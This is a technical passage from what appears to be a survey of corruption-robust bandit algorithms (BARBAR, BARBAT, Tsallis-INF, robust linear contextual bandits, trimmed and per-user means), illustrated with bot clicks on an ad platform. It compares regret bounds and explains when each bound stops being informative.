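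However, BARBAR's constants are too large for practical use on ad platforms. For two ads and a million page views, λ rises from about 6,600 to about 20,000 as δ falls from one half to one in a million. With λ in this range, the run ends during the fourth epoch. BARBAR would have shown the two ads with equal probability throughout and lost about 50,000 clicks. Anyone using it on a run of this length would have to choose a much smaller λ and give up the formal guarantee.

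### How BARBAT removes the factor K

Gupta and colleagues show that BARBAR's losses can actually grow with the factor K in its bound, using an example in which the adversary hides the best arm for a whole epoch. In the ad setting, suppose there are K − 1 ads like B, all with a click rate of 0.5, and consider a late epoch of N page views, almost all of which go to A. The bots lower A's apparent rate to 0.5 by erasing C = 0.1N clicks. All the ads now look equally good, so their estimated gaps fall to the minimum, and BARBAR plans to show each ad about 4N times. The next epoch is K times as long as it would have been, and showing the inferior ads loses about 4(K − 1) × 0.1N = 4(K − 1)C clicks. With 20 ads, the platform loses about 76 real clicks for each click the bots erase.

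The adversary gains this leverage by stretching the epoch. In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) therefore fix the epoch lengths in advance in their version of BARBAR, called BARBAT. Epoch m has about Kλ_m 4^(m−1) rounds, where λ_m replaces λ and grows slowly with m. The arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets all the rounds left over after every other arm gets λ_m/D(a)² planned draws, as in BARBAR. Whatever the adversary does, each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the previous one.

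In the example with K ads, hiding A's advantage for an epoch of N rounds still takes C = 0.1N erased clicks. But BARBAT's next epoch has only slightly more than 4N rounds, compared with 4KN in BARBAR. Even if BARBAT divides those rounds equally among the ads, it loses slightly more than 0.4N clicks, or 4C, however many ads there are.

Relying on the leading arm is risky because it may be ahead only by luck, and late epochs are long enough for such a mistake to add a lot of regret. Hu and Chen therefore require more certainty as the epochs grow, keeping the allowed failure probability in each epoch below one divided by its length. This also means that the learner doesn't need to know T in advance. BARBAT also caps every average at 1, the highest possible reward, because dividing by the planned number of draws, as BARBAR does, can produce a higher value.

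The expected regret on true rewards is of order

$$C + \sum_{\Delta(a)>0}\frac{\log T\,\log(KT)}{\Delta(a)} + \frac{K\log(1/\Delta)\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

where Δ in the last term is the smallest positive gap. That term can be large when there are many arms and two of them are nearly equal, but it does not grow with T.

Hu and Chen present this as the answer to the open question about the factor K. The advance looks somewhat smaller in their comparison table, which lists a 2021 result by Liu, Li and Li. For a single learner, that result already has C in place of KC, but with K log² T/Δ instead of the sum over gaps. BARBAT improves on it by ensuring that an arm with a large gap adds little regret as the run gets longer, even if another arm is hard to distinguish from the best.

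### Tsallis-INF

BARBAR and BARBAT start from an algorithm for honest rewards and make it robust. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) instead designed Tsallis-INF for rewards that an adversary chooses freely. Its regret on such rewards is of order √(KT), the best possible order. With the same settings, it also has logarithmic regret on honest rewards.

In place of rewards it works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After each draw, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it drew that arm and adds the result to the arm's estimated total L(a). It then sets the probability of drawing arm a in round t to

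$$p_t(a) = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,\bigl(L(a)-x\bigr)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where x is the number, below all the estimated totals, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule comes from minimising the estimated loss plus a penalty, called the Tsallis entropy, that keeps the probabilities from concentrating too quickly on one arm.

On honest data, L(B) exceeds L(A) by about tΔ after t rounds, so the formula gives B a probability of roughly 1/(tΔ²). At page view 100,000, this probability is about one in a thousand. Over T rounds, the algorithm shows B about log T/Δ² times and incurs a regret of order log T/Δ. The probability falls with the inverse square of the gap, as in BARBAR, but this algorithm adjusts it every round instead of working in epochs.

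The analysis under corruption compares two inequalities. Write R for the expected regret on corrupted rewards, measured against the arm with the highest true mean. Whatever rewards the adversary fixes, R is at most

$$c\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\neq a^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}}$$

for some constant c, apart from small terms and with p_t(a) standing for its average over runs. On the other hand, each draw of arm a costs Δ(a) in true mean reward, and corruption can hide at most 2C of the total cost. R is therefore at least the sum of Δ(a)p_t(a) over all rounds and inferior arms, minus 2C. Zimmert and Seldin call a condition of this kind a *self-bounding constraint*.

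Now take twice the upper bound and subtract the lower one. What remains is again an upper bound on R:

$$R \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\neq a^*}\left(2c\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}} - \Delta(a)\,p_t(a)\right) + 2C$$

Each bracket is at most c²/(tΔ(a)), whatever the probability, because the square root wins for small probabilities and the linear term for large ones. Adding 1/t over the rounds gives about ln T, so R is at most of order C plus the sum of log T/Δ(a). When C is large, subtracting a smaller multiple of the lower bound gives a better result:

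$$R = O\!\left(S + \sqrt{C\,S}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}$$

In the running example S is 138. With C = 10,000 the square root is about 1,200, so the bound looks far smaller than C. But the bound is for regret on corrupted rewards. Regret on true rewards can be larger by up to 2C, which brings back a term of order C that no algorithm can avoid when regret is measured this way. The square root therefore helps only a platform that earns money from false clicks as well as real ones. Hu and Chen convert the bound to true rewards and list it as C plus the sum of log T/Δ(a), which is one logarithm better than their own bound.

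Besides corruption, the self-bounding constraint covers settings where the arms' means drift over time but the gaps between them stay fixed, with or without an adversary corrupting the rewards. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightens the bound in all these cases.

Tsallis-INF has limitations that the epoch-based algorithms avoid. Its guarantee is for expected regret, whereas BARBAR's holds with high probability. The original proof also needs a single best arm, because a second arm with a gap of zero would make log T/Δ infinite, although Hu and Chen list a later analysis that drops this assumption. They also object that methods of this family must solve an optimisation problem in every round. This matters little in an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner only has to find the one number x, but it matters more when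 the learner picks several arms at once or several machines have to share the work. The algorithm also divides losses by probabilities, which a strong adversary can exploit.

### Linear contextual bandits

A real ad platform has too many ads to learn each click rate separately, and the rates depend on the visitor. In a *linear contextual bandit* problem, a list x of d numbers, called features, describes each option on each page view. The features might encode the ad's topic and the visitor's country. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the d unknown weights are the same for every ad and page view, so what the learner finds out about one ad helps it predict the others.

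OFUL, the standard algorithm for rewards without corruption, estimates the weights with a form of least squares. For each option it also computes an uncertainty u(x), which is small if it has often chosen options with similar features. It then chooses the option with the highest predicted reward plus β times the uncertainty, where β is of order √d. UCB uses the same principle. OFUL's regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

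A single false reward can do great harm here if it concerns an option with unusual features, because few other observations contradict it. Raising β by an amount of order C covers this risk, but the regret then contains a term of order dC√T. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead give uncertain observations less weight in the least-squares fit. An observation with uncertainty u gets weight

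$$w = \min\left\{1, \frac{\gamma}{u}\right\}$$

for some threshold γ. A false reward that is off by c can move the estimate by at most about |c| × w × u, measured on the scale that the algorithm uses for its confidence region. With these weights that is never more than γ|c|, and all the corruption together moves it by at most γC. Choosing γ = √d/C keeps this at √d, no more than random noise does anyway, so β can stay of order √d.

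The price is that the learner discards part of its information about unfamiliar options. The regret in a round is at most 2βu. Over the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to about √(dT). Over the rounds with reduced weight, they add up to about d/γ, which is √d × C. Multiplying both by β gives

$$d\sqrt{T} + d\,C$$

He et al. measure regret using the true rewards and allow a strong adversary, so the corruption C counts only changes to rewards the learner saw. Their regret bound matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

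This result requires knowing C. When C is unknown, He and colleagues advise running the algorithm as if C were √T. The regret is then of order d√T if the true corruption is at most √T, but may be linear in T if it is larger. For a million page views, the limit is 1,000 false clicks. They prove that no algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data can do substantially better against a strong adversary. Against a weak adversary, an existing method avoids this limit by running the algorithm with several guesses for C and selecting among them. Its regret is of order d√T + dC, where C is now the larger total that counts the worst change to any option.

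Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, deal with noise that is occasionally enormous, as purchase amounts can be even when every customer is honest. They assume only that the p-th power of the noise has a finite average, for some p above 1 and at most 2, so the variance may be infinite. Their algorithm uses the Huber loss, which squares small prediction errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. It also scales down the errors of uncertain observations, much as He and colleagues do. When the noise has the same limit in every round, the regret is of order

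$$d\,T^{1/p} + d\,T^{1/p-1/2}\max(1, C)$$

which for p = 2 is again d√T + dC. The algorithm takes the same time for every update, whereas the earlier method for corruption combined with heavy-tailed noise refits all past data in each round. In a simulation of 5,000 rounds with finite variance and C = 100, the two had similar regret, but the new one ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite variance, the earlier method's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption. Tani and Futami say that their algorithm does not need to know C. For that case, however, the user must supply an upper limit, and the limit replaces C in the bound.

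*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds resource limits, such as an advertising budget that each showing partly uses up. An adversary can then falsify the recorded costs as well as the rewards. If an expensive ad repeatedly appears cheap, the learner favours it while recorded spending still appears to be on plan. The algorithm penalises the use of each resource, raises the penalty when recorded use runs ahead of plan, and widens its confidence intervals for both rewards and costs. It stops before recorded use can exceed the budget, so true use can exceed the budget by at most the total amount by which the costs were falsified.

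If the combined corruption of rewards and costs is at most Γ, the regret is of order √T + Γ, provided that the options chosen in normal operation are varied enough to identify the weights. A platform cannot easily check this condition beforehand, because it depends on the algorithm's future choices. Without it, the learner can explore at random in some rounds, which requires only varied visitors but raises the regret to order T^(2/3) + ΓT^(1/3). When the size of the corruption is unknown, the algorithm incurs further regret from comparing different guesses of it.

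### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constant factors, and the rows for linear problems also leave out logarithms. Sums run over the inferior arms, Δ is each arm's gap, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. For a weak adversary, C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. For a strong adversary, C includes only changes to the rewards the learner saw.

| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Regret bound | Adversary | Regret measured on |
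|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with widened intervals (Lykouris and colleagues) | C | KC + Σ log T/Δ | Weak or strong | True rewards, with high probability |
| Multi-layer race (Lykouris and colleagues) | Nothing about C | Σ (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) log(KT/δ)/Δ | Weak | Corrupted or true rewards, with probability 1 − δ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Nothing about C | KC + Σ log T log(K log T/δ)/Δ | Weak | True rewards, with probability 1 − δ |
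| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | Nothing about C | C + Σ log T log(KT)/Δ + K log(1/Δ_min) log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min | Weak | True rewards, in expectation |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | Nothing about C | S + √(CS), with S = Σ log T/Δ | Weak | Corrupted rewards, in expectation |
| Tsallis-INF, converted (Hu and Chen) | Nothing about C | C + Σ log T/Δ | Weak | True rewards, in expectation |
| Weighted least squares (He and colleagues) | C | d√T + dC | Strong | True rewards, with high probability |
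| The same, set for C = √T (He and colleagues) | Nothing about C | d√T if C ≤ √T, otherwise up to T | Strong | True rewards, with high probability |
| Huber loss for heavy-tailed noise (Tani and Futami) | C or an upper limit on it | dT^(1/p) + dT^(1/p − 1/2) max(1, C) | Strong | True rewards, with high probability |
| Resource limits, varied choices (Wang, Li and colleagues) | Upper limit Γ on the combined corruption | √T + Γ | Weak | True rewards, in expectation, against the best plan within budget |

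## What happens when corruption grows in proportion to time?

If bots account for a steady 1% of an ad platform's traffic, the total corruption C grows with the number of page views, and so do the regret bounds of the last section. Up to constant factors, every bound for true rewards is at least C, so at a steady corruption rate none of them guarantees that the average loss per page view will shrink as the learner gathers data. A better algorithm would not change this, because an adversary can force a loss of order C on any algorithm.

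### Why every algorithm can lose about C

Lykouris and colleagues proved this for a gap of 1 by making two arms look identical for C rounds. A similar argument works for any gap, including the one between ads A and B.

The adversary in the first section sees the true rewards and makes both ads appear to have a click rate of 0.55. In 30% of rounds, A would earn a click and B would not. The adversary picks one in six of these rounds at random, which is 50,000 rounds or 5% of the total, and swaps the two ads' rewards in them.

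In a second problem, B has the true click rate of 0.6 and A has 0.5, and the adversary swaps their roles in its attack. The learner cannot tell the two problems apart, because in both, whichever ad it shows gets a click with probability 0.55, regardless of what happened before. It therefore shows A the same average number of times, N, in both. Its expected regret is Δ(T − N) when A is the better ad and ΔN when B is. These add up to ΔT, so in at least one of the problems the learner loses an average of at least ΔT/2, or 50,000 clicks. This holds even if the learner knows C or the adversary's whole plan.

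The adversary has used a budget of 50,000 to cause an average loss of 50,000, and shorter attacks do just as much damage per unit of budget. Hiding the gap for m rounds takes a budget of about Δm/2 and makes the learner lose Δm/2 on average. With a budget of 10,000, equal to 1% of the number of rounds, the adversary can hide the gap for the first 200,000 page views, and the learner loses 10,000 clicks on average. So for any C up to ΔT/2, no algorithm can guarantee a regret on true rewards much below C.

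An adversary who cannot see the true rewards has to interfere more often. Suppose it picks a share ρ of the rounds blindly and records no click for A and a click for B in each of them. A's apparent rate becomes 0.6(1 − ρ) and B's becomes 0.5(1 − ρ) + ρ. These are equal when

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

which is about 9.1% for a gap of 0.1. In a fifth of those rounds the true rewards already were what the adversary wanted, so the budget it uses is only about 73,000. That is still well above the 50,000 it needs when it can see the rewards.

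### When false clicks count as real

This argument fails if the platform also earns money from false clicks and so measures regret on corrupted rewards, because the learner then loses nothing while the ads look alike. Lykouris and colleagues prove a loss of order C for this case too, but only for algorithms whose regret on honest data is at most of order log T/Δ. Such an algorithm can show an ad that looks inferior only about log T/Δ² times in the whole run, and the proof relies on the long stretches in which it rarely shows that ad.

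1. Suppose A appears to have a click rate of 0.4, against 0.5 for B. Divide the run into blocks, each of which ends at three times the round in which it began. There are on the order of log T blocks, so in at least one of them the learner shows A only a constant number of times on average, however long the block is.
2. A's true click rate is in fact 0.6. The adversary makes it look like 0.4 from the first page view until that block begins, at round m, and then stops.
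3. With some fixed probability, the learner shows A so rarely between rounds m and 3m that it does not notice the improvement and keeps showing B.

Up to round m, the learner gains at most about Δm over always showing A, because B looks better by Δ. In the next 2m rounds it loses about 2Δm, so overall it is behind by roughly Δm. The adversary has used a budget of at most m.

The probability in step 3 stays fixed as the run gets longer, but it can be extremely small. For a gap of 0.1 and the guarantee of UCB1, the proof gives a value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the limit and is barely relevant to a run of a million page views. It is also compatible with the bound of order √(C log T/Δ) for Tsallis-INF, because that bound concerns expected regret, where runs in which the learner reacts early and finishes ahead of A can offset the runs in which it does not.

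Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, bound expected regret directly from below. Their adversary stops corrupting once the learner draws the disguised arm too often, so that low-regret runs cannot cancel high-regret ones. For a single learner and two arms with a gap between 1/4 and 1/2, they state that expected regret is at least of order C − √(T log T) on corrupted rewards and at least of order C on true rewards. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes that the learner has logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data.

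However, the theorem is about budgets that grow more slowly than T, and the adversary in the proof may need more. Unless the learner triggers the stopping rule, the adversary keeps corrupting rewards until the run ends, which takes a budget of order T. This makes the claim about corrupted rewards seem less secure, but the claim about true rewards still holds, because exchanging the ads proves it without any condition on the algorithm.

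### What a strong adversary adds

Wang and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can make any algorithm lose an amount of order KC, where C counts only changes to rewards that the learner sees.

The factor K arises because a strong adversary needs to corrupt a reward only when the learner draws the good arm. Suppose one of K ads would get a click every time and the others never would, and the adversary erases every click. The learner then sees only zeros, whichever ad it shows. In the first KC page views, at least one ad appears no more than C times on average. If that is the good ad, the adversary erases only about C clicks while the learner misses (K − 1)C. A weak adversary facing a randomising learner would have to erase a click in all KC rounds. With 20 ads, the platform can miss 19 clicks for each one that a strong adversary erases.

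If the learner knows C, elimination with widened intervals achieves regret of the best possible order. Wang and colleagues also give a version whose regret bound, √(KT log T) + KC, doesn't depend on the gaps between arms, which is better when some arms are nearly equal. This version stops eliminating arms after a set number of draws and divides the remaining rounds equally among the arms left.

The situation is much worse if the learner does not know C. As the section on attacks described, a strong adversary can force linear regret with a budget of the same order as the algorithm's regret on honest data. Wang and colleagues derive from this how any bound must trade one kind of loss against the other. Take an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

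$$T^{\theta} + C^{\varphi}$$

with θ between 1/2 and 1. On honest data it loses at most about T^θ, so a budget of that order is enough to force a loss of order T. The bound must allow for this loss, so T^(θφ) has to be at least of order T, which means that φ is at least 1/θ. An algorithm that loses √T on honest data therefore cannot have a corruption term smaller than C². If its honest regret is only logarithmic, no fixed power of C will do. The same reasoning for a bound of the form T^θ × C^φ shows that φ must be at least 1/θ − 1.

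Wang and colleagues then construct algorithms that match these limits in C and T, up to logarithmic factors. One works in phases, each with its own length and allowance for corruption, and has regret of order √(KT) + KC². The others run about log₂ T copies of a known-budget algorithm, each with a different guess for C, and use a model-selection method to choose among them. Their expected regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) × T^(2/3), depending on the method. For a fixed number of arms, the phased algorithm has the best bound up to a corruption of about T^(4/9). Above that, the √(KC) × T^(2/3) bound is the smallest, until it too exceeds T at a corruption of T^(2/3).

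### Putting C = ρT into the bounds

A learner that always shows the wrong ad loses ΔT, so a bound above ΔT is uninformative. If the adversary changes rewards by a full unit in a share ρ of the rounds, C equals ρT. The table shows the share at which the corruption term alone reaches ΔT. It sets hidden constants to 1, which favours the algorithms, and assumes a single inferior arm for the multi-layer race.

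| Corruption term | Algorithm | Share at which the bound says nothing | Ads A and B, a million page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | BARBAT, or Tsallis-INF on true rewards | Δ | 10% |
| KC | BARBAR, or elimination with widened intervals | Δ/K | 5% |
| KC log²(KT/δ)/Δ | Multi-layer race | Δ²/(K log²(KT/δ)) | 0.0014% with δ = 1% |
| KC² | Phased elimination, strong adversary, C unknown | √(Δ/(KT)) | 0.02% |
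| KC√T | Model selection, strong adversary, C unknown | Δ/(K√T) | 0.005% |
| √(KC) × T^(2/3) | Model selection, other method | Δ²/(K T^(1/3)) | 0.005% |

In the first two rows, the permissible share does not depend on the length of the run. In the last three, it shrinks towards zero as T grows, so any constant rate of corruption, however low, eventually makes the bound useless. The race has the same problem, though its share shrinks only through a logarithmic factor. For a million page views, 14 false records are enough to make its bound uninformative.

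Tani and Futami call a bound that adds C to the usual regret the standard benchmark for robust bandit algorithms. In linear contextual problems with d features, it takes the form d√T + dC. If C = ρT and choosing badly loses Δ per round on average, this bound is uninformative once ρ reaches Δ/d, because it then exceeds the regret from choosing badly in every round. With 50 features and a Δ of 0.1, that threshold is 0.2%. Tani and Futami's own bound for heavy-tailed noise is weaker when the noise has infinite variance. Its corruption term then includes a power of T as well as C, so it grows faster than T when C is proportional to T.

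Only the bound for Tsallis-INF on corrupted rewards stays informative at every steady rate of corruption. With 5% of the rounds corrupted, it is about 2,600 clicks, again ignoring the constant. But when the adversary makes both ads look alike, always showing B satisfies that bound and still loses 100,000 real clicks.

The constants matter a good deal in practice. Suppose the platform uses widened intervals and allows for false rewards in 1% of the rounds, so that C = 10,000. Even if every click is genuine, it takes about 253,000 showings of each ad to eliminate B, and the platform loses about 25,000 clicks. If it allows for more than about 2.1%, which is below the 5% limit given in the table for this method, the run ends before it can eliminate B. It then shows both ads equally often throughout and loses 50,000 clicks, the same as if it chose ads by tossing a coin.

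### How much a small share can cost

One false reward in a hundred does not necessarily defeat an algorithm designed for a corruption budget, even if the algorithm's bound is uninformative. Against a weak adversary, the argument with exchanged ads rules out success over the whole run only when the share of false rewards reaches Δ/2, which is 5% here. At 1%, BARBAT's bound is of order 10,000 clicks out of a possible 100,000, although its constant may close much of that gap.

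Real gaps are usually far smaller than 0.1, so an adversary can hide them by corrupting a tiny share of the rounds. If visitors click A on 1.1% of page views and B on 1%, the gap is 0.001. An adversary who sees the true rewards can hide this gap for the entire run by altering 0.05% of the rounds, or 500 in a million. Over a million rounds, the platform can lose at most 1,000 clicks this way, because the ads are almost equally good. A weak adversary who corrupts a share ρ of the rounds can make a good algorithm lose on the order of ρ per round. If the corruption rate stays constant, the average loss need not fall to zero, but it stays roughly proportional to that rate.

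A strong adversary can defeat any algorithm that performs well on honest data by corrupting a small share of the rewards, if the adversary's budget is unknown. When the algorithm's regret without corruption is of order √T, a budget of order √T is enough. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1% of a million rewards but only 0.01% of a hundred million. An algorithm that is given the budget can avoid this, but it then loses more clicks even when no rewards are corrupted.

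### False rewards spread evenly over the run

To hide the gap for 200,000 page views on a budget of 1%, the adversary has to concentrate that budget in a fifth of the run, where it corrupts 5% of the rounds. It can do much less damage if something prevents this concentration.

Suppose that at every moment, at most 1% of each ad's records so far are false. Corruption then shifts each ad's average by at most 0.01, so A still appears at least 0.08 better than B, apart from luck. Ordinary elimination, which makes no allowance for corruption, typically drops B after about 17,000 showings of each ad instead of 11,000. The platform loses about 1,700 clicks instead of 1,100, even if a strong adversary chooses which clicks to erase. If the same 10,000 false records all came at the start of the run, the adversary could make any algorithm lose about 10,000 clicks, and ordinary elimination nearly 100,000.

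Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, study this kind of restriction. At any time, no more than a fixed share of the rewards recorded for each arm can be false. Within that limit, the adversary is as strong as possible, since it knows all past and future rewards and can record any number. Their main application is education, where a platform might use students' ratings to choose among explanations of a maths problem. They cite survey research estimating that 1% to 30% of answers are careless, most often around 8% to 12%.

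If the adversary can record any number as a reward, a single false record can move a plain average as far as it likes. Niss and Tewari therefore give UCB a *trimmed mean*, which discards a share q of an arm's highest rewards and the same share of its lowest, then averages the rest. This removes extreme false records, and those that remain cannot shift the average much. They also widen UCB's bonus slightly, because trimming leaves fewer rewards to average. The learner must choose q in advance, and q must be at least the share of false rewards.

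The ratings in their simulations, which run from 0 to 10, show why this helps. True ratings average 9 for the best option and 8 for the others. Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of the best option's ratings with 0 and 10% of another option's ratings with 10. The plain averages become 8.1 and 8.2, which puts the options in the wrong order. Discarding the top and bottom tenth of each option's ratings gives averages of about 8.9 and 8.3, which are in the right order. The medians, 9 and 8, are also in the right order.

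Trimming does not help when the rewards are clicks, because every record is 0 or 1 and a false record looks exactly like a true one. Discarding a share q of the records from each end turns a click rate p into (p − q)/(1 − 2q), which never changes the order of two ads. Medians are worse, because any two ads that visitors click on less than half the time both have a median of 0. Only the limit on the share of false records protects a platform that counts clicks.

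Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019) used medians earlier, in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*. Niss and Tewari describe the algorithm as UCB with the median in place of the average, and say it has a guarantee on true rewards when these follow a normal distribution. The false rewards must be bounded, though the learner need not know the bound. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm's regret is of order C plus the usual sum over gaps, but point out that corruption in each round must be independent of earlier corruption. This excludes adversaries that concentrate their corruption or react to what the learner has done.

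Niss and Tewari's own guarantee covers only low rates. For rewards between 0 and 1, regret on true rewards is of order √(KT log T) as long as q is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{4(\Delta+4)}$$

which is 0.6% for a gap of 0.1. For larger values of q, up to a quarter, they give a bound with an extra term that grows with both q and T. They also remark that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if the share of false rewards exceeds the smallest gap. For clicks, the example with exchanged ads shows that the trouble starts at about half the gap.

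Their simulations test much higher shares of false ratings than the 0.6% that the theory covers. With five options and 1,000 rounds, they falsified 5% or 10% of the ratings at random times, lowering those of the best option and raising the others. As the share increased, the regret of the robust versions of UCB rose only slightly, while that of Tsallis-INF rose clearly. These results are averages over just ten runs, though, and the adversary drew its false ratings at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones. Setting q too high raised regret only slightly, even when there were no false ratings.

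When all the false ratings came at the beginning, every algorithm Niss and Tewari tested did badly, although Tsallis-INF recovered to some extent. The guarantee did not apply because such an attack exceeds the limit on the share of false ratings at each moment. BARBAR can in principle recover from it, but Niss and Tewari left BARBAR out because a run of 1,000 rounds is over before its first epoch ends. They describe early corruption in short runs as an open problem.

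### When chance decides which rewards are false

A limit on the share of false rewards at every moment needs some justification. One possibility is that corruption occurs at random. If each page view has the same small probability of coming from a bot, independently of the others, the false records are spread over the run. Statisticians call this *Huber contamination*, after Peter Huber, who introduced such a model in 1964.

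How much contamination a learner can tolerate depends on how much the true rewards of two arms overlap. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two arms assign to any set of outcomes. If chance picks the rounds, the adversary can make the arms indistinguishable only when the share of false rewards is at least

$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

For ads A and B, D is the gap of 0.1, which gives the 9.1% calculated earlier. For the ratings with averages of 9 and 8, D is about 0.36, and the adversary needs to corrupt about 27% of the records. If rewards have so little noise that the two arms almost never give the same reward, D is close to 1, and the adversary needs to corrupt nearly half of all records.

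Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, designed an algorithm that takes advantage of low noise in linear contextual bandits. In each round the learner chooses an option, and then a biased coin decides, with probability ρ, whether the round is corrupted. If it is, the adversary may record anything, knowing the option and the whole history. It is thus a strong adversary in what it writes but has no say in when it can write. For any ρ just short of one half, regret on true rewards is at most of order

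$$\sigma\rho\sqrt{K\log(1/\rho)}\;T$$

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Here σ measures the noise in honest rewards. The range of the rewards does not appear in the leading term, whereas existing methods had an average loss that grew with it.

A bound proportional to the noise helps little for clicks, because their noise is about as large as their range. But suppose a platform has two options with rewards between 0 and 1 and noise of only 0.01, and that 5% of the records are false. Taking the hidden constant as 1, the loss over a million rounds is about 1,200. A bound proportional to the range would be on the order of 50,000.

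The algorithm first reduces the bandit problem to predicting each option's reward from its features. It then alternates between fitting the predictions by ordinary least squares and reweighting the observations so that those which fit badly count for less. A constraint on the reweighting keeps the algorithm from discarding nearly all its information about any one kind of option. Chen and colleagues prove that simpler methods cannot match this result, because any method that only minimises a convex loss, such as the Huber loss or the sum of absolute errors, has a prediction error that grows with the range of the rewards.

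Some loss from random contamination is unavoidable. For the prediction problem, Chen and colleagues show that any method's typical error is at least of order σρ, so more data cannot eliminate this error unless the rewards are free of noise.

The harm also depends on whether chance or an adversary picks which observations are corrupted. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a feature is 1 for a small share ρ of observations and 0 for the rest, so only that share reveals anything about the feature's effect. An adversary who can choose which observations to corrupt falsifies that entire share, and the learner cannot tell whether the effect is positive or negative. On an ad platform, the feature might mark visitors from a country that supplies 1% of the traffic. If 1% of all records are false and chance picks them, about 1% of the records from that country are false. Bots that concentrate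 on the country could falsify all of its records without increasing the total number of false records.

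## Why does it help to know which user sent each reward?

The restrictions in the last section limit how many records are false and when they can arrive, but restricting who can send false records helps far more. Suppose every record on the ad platform carries a user identifier. The platform still cannot tell which users are honest, but an adversary who controls 10% of the users can falsify only those users' records, so the other 90% still report their true clicks.

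The total corruption is as large as ever. If all users are equally active, about 10% of the records are false throughout the run, so C grows in proportion to T. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, accept that a learner can do little against a general adversary with such a budget. Theirs has one too, but it "cannot corrupt the rewards of the good users", and this lets the learner find the best policy despite the growing total. The assumption suits many online services, where an attacker can add fake users, as in the attacks of Zeng and colleagues, but cannot rewrite what all the real ones report. (How many fake accounts an attacker can open is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

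### Pooled and per-user averages

Suppose the adversarial 10% of users never click on ad A and always click on ad B, while the other users click on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5. If the platform pools all its records, A's click rate appears to be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and B's appears to be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The platform then ranks the worse ad higher, and it becomes more confident in that ranking as page views accumulate.

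The platform could instead average each user's rewards first. If it shows A 100 times to each of 1,000 randomly chosen users, and B 100 times to each of 1,000 others, each group has about 100 adversarial users. A single honest reward from A has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.049. About 95% of the honest users in A's group have averages between 0.5 and 0.7, while the adversarial users have averages of 0, twelve standard deviations below the honest mean of 0.6. In B's group, the honest averages are around 0.5 and the adversarial ones are all 1.

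The platform then takes the trimmed mean of these user averages, discarding the lowest 10% and the highest 10%. In A's group, this removes the 100 adversarial users and the 100 honest users who clicked most. Losing those honest users makes A's estimate a little low, at about 0.590. B's estimate is about 0.511, so the ads are in the right order again and most of the gap between them remains. The median of the user averages gives 0.59 for A and 0.51 for B.

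Trimming extreme values cannot help with single clicks, because each is recorded as 0 or 1 and a false value looks the same as a real one. If the algorithm knows which user sent each reward, it can trim users' averages instead. A user's average over 100 page views can take 101 different values, so a false average can be noticeably different from the others.

The platform has to group its records by user. If it put them into random groups of 100, nearly every group would contain about ten false records, and the group averages would cluster around 0.54 and 0.55. A standard method called median-of-means uses random groups and takes the median of their averages. The analysis in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) requires more than twice as many groups as false records, so that most groups are certain to contain no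 false records. If 10% of records are false, each group must then have fewer than five records on average. When the platform groups by user, only 10% of the groups contain false records, however large the groups are.

### The damage a careful adversary can still do

An average of 0 is easy to spot, so adversarial users might try to look honest. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, explain why this achieves little. To avoid detection, a false average must lie within a few standard deviations of the truth. Suppose all adversarial users in A's group click 50 times out of 100, two standard deviations below the honest rate of 0.6. Even a plain average over all users is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. With 10,000 page views per user, the standard deviation falls to 0.0049, which puts an average of 0.5 twenty standard deviations below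 the honest rate. To stay within two, the adversarial users must report about 0.59, which moves the overall average by only 0.001. The damage shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of page views per user, so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of ten.

Hiding does not help the adversary against the trimmed mean. Lowering one user's average can never raise the trimmed mean, so the users who report 0 for A already lower its estimate as much as they can. The next table therefore shows the worst case for 10% adversarial users and 10% trimming at each end, with enough users that random variation is negligible.

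| Showings per user | Trimmed mean for A (true rate 0.6) | Trimmed mean for B (true rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.545 |
| 25 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 100 | 0.590 | 0.511 |
| 10,000 | 0.599 | 0.501 |

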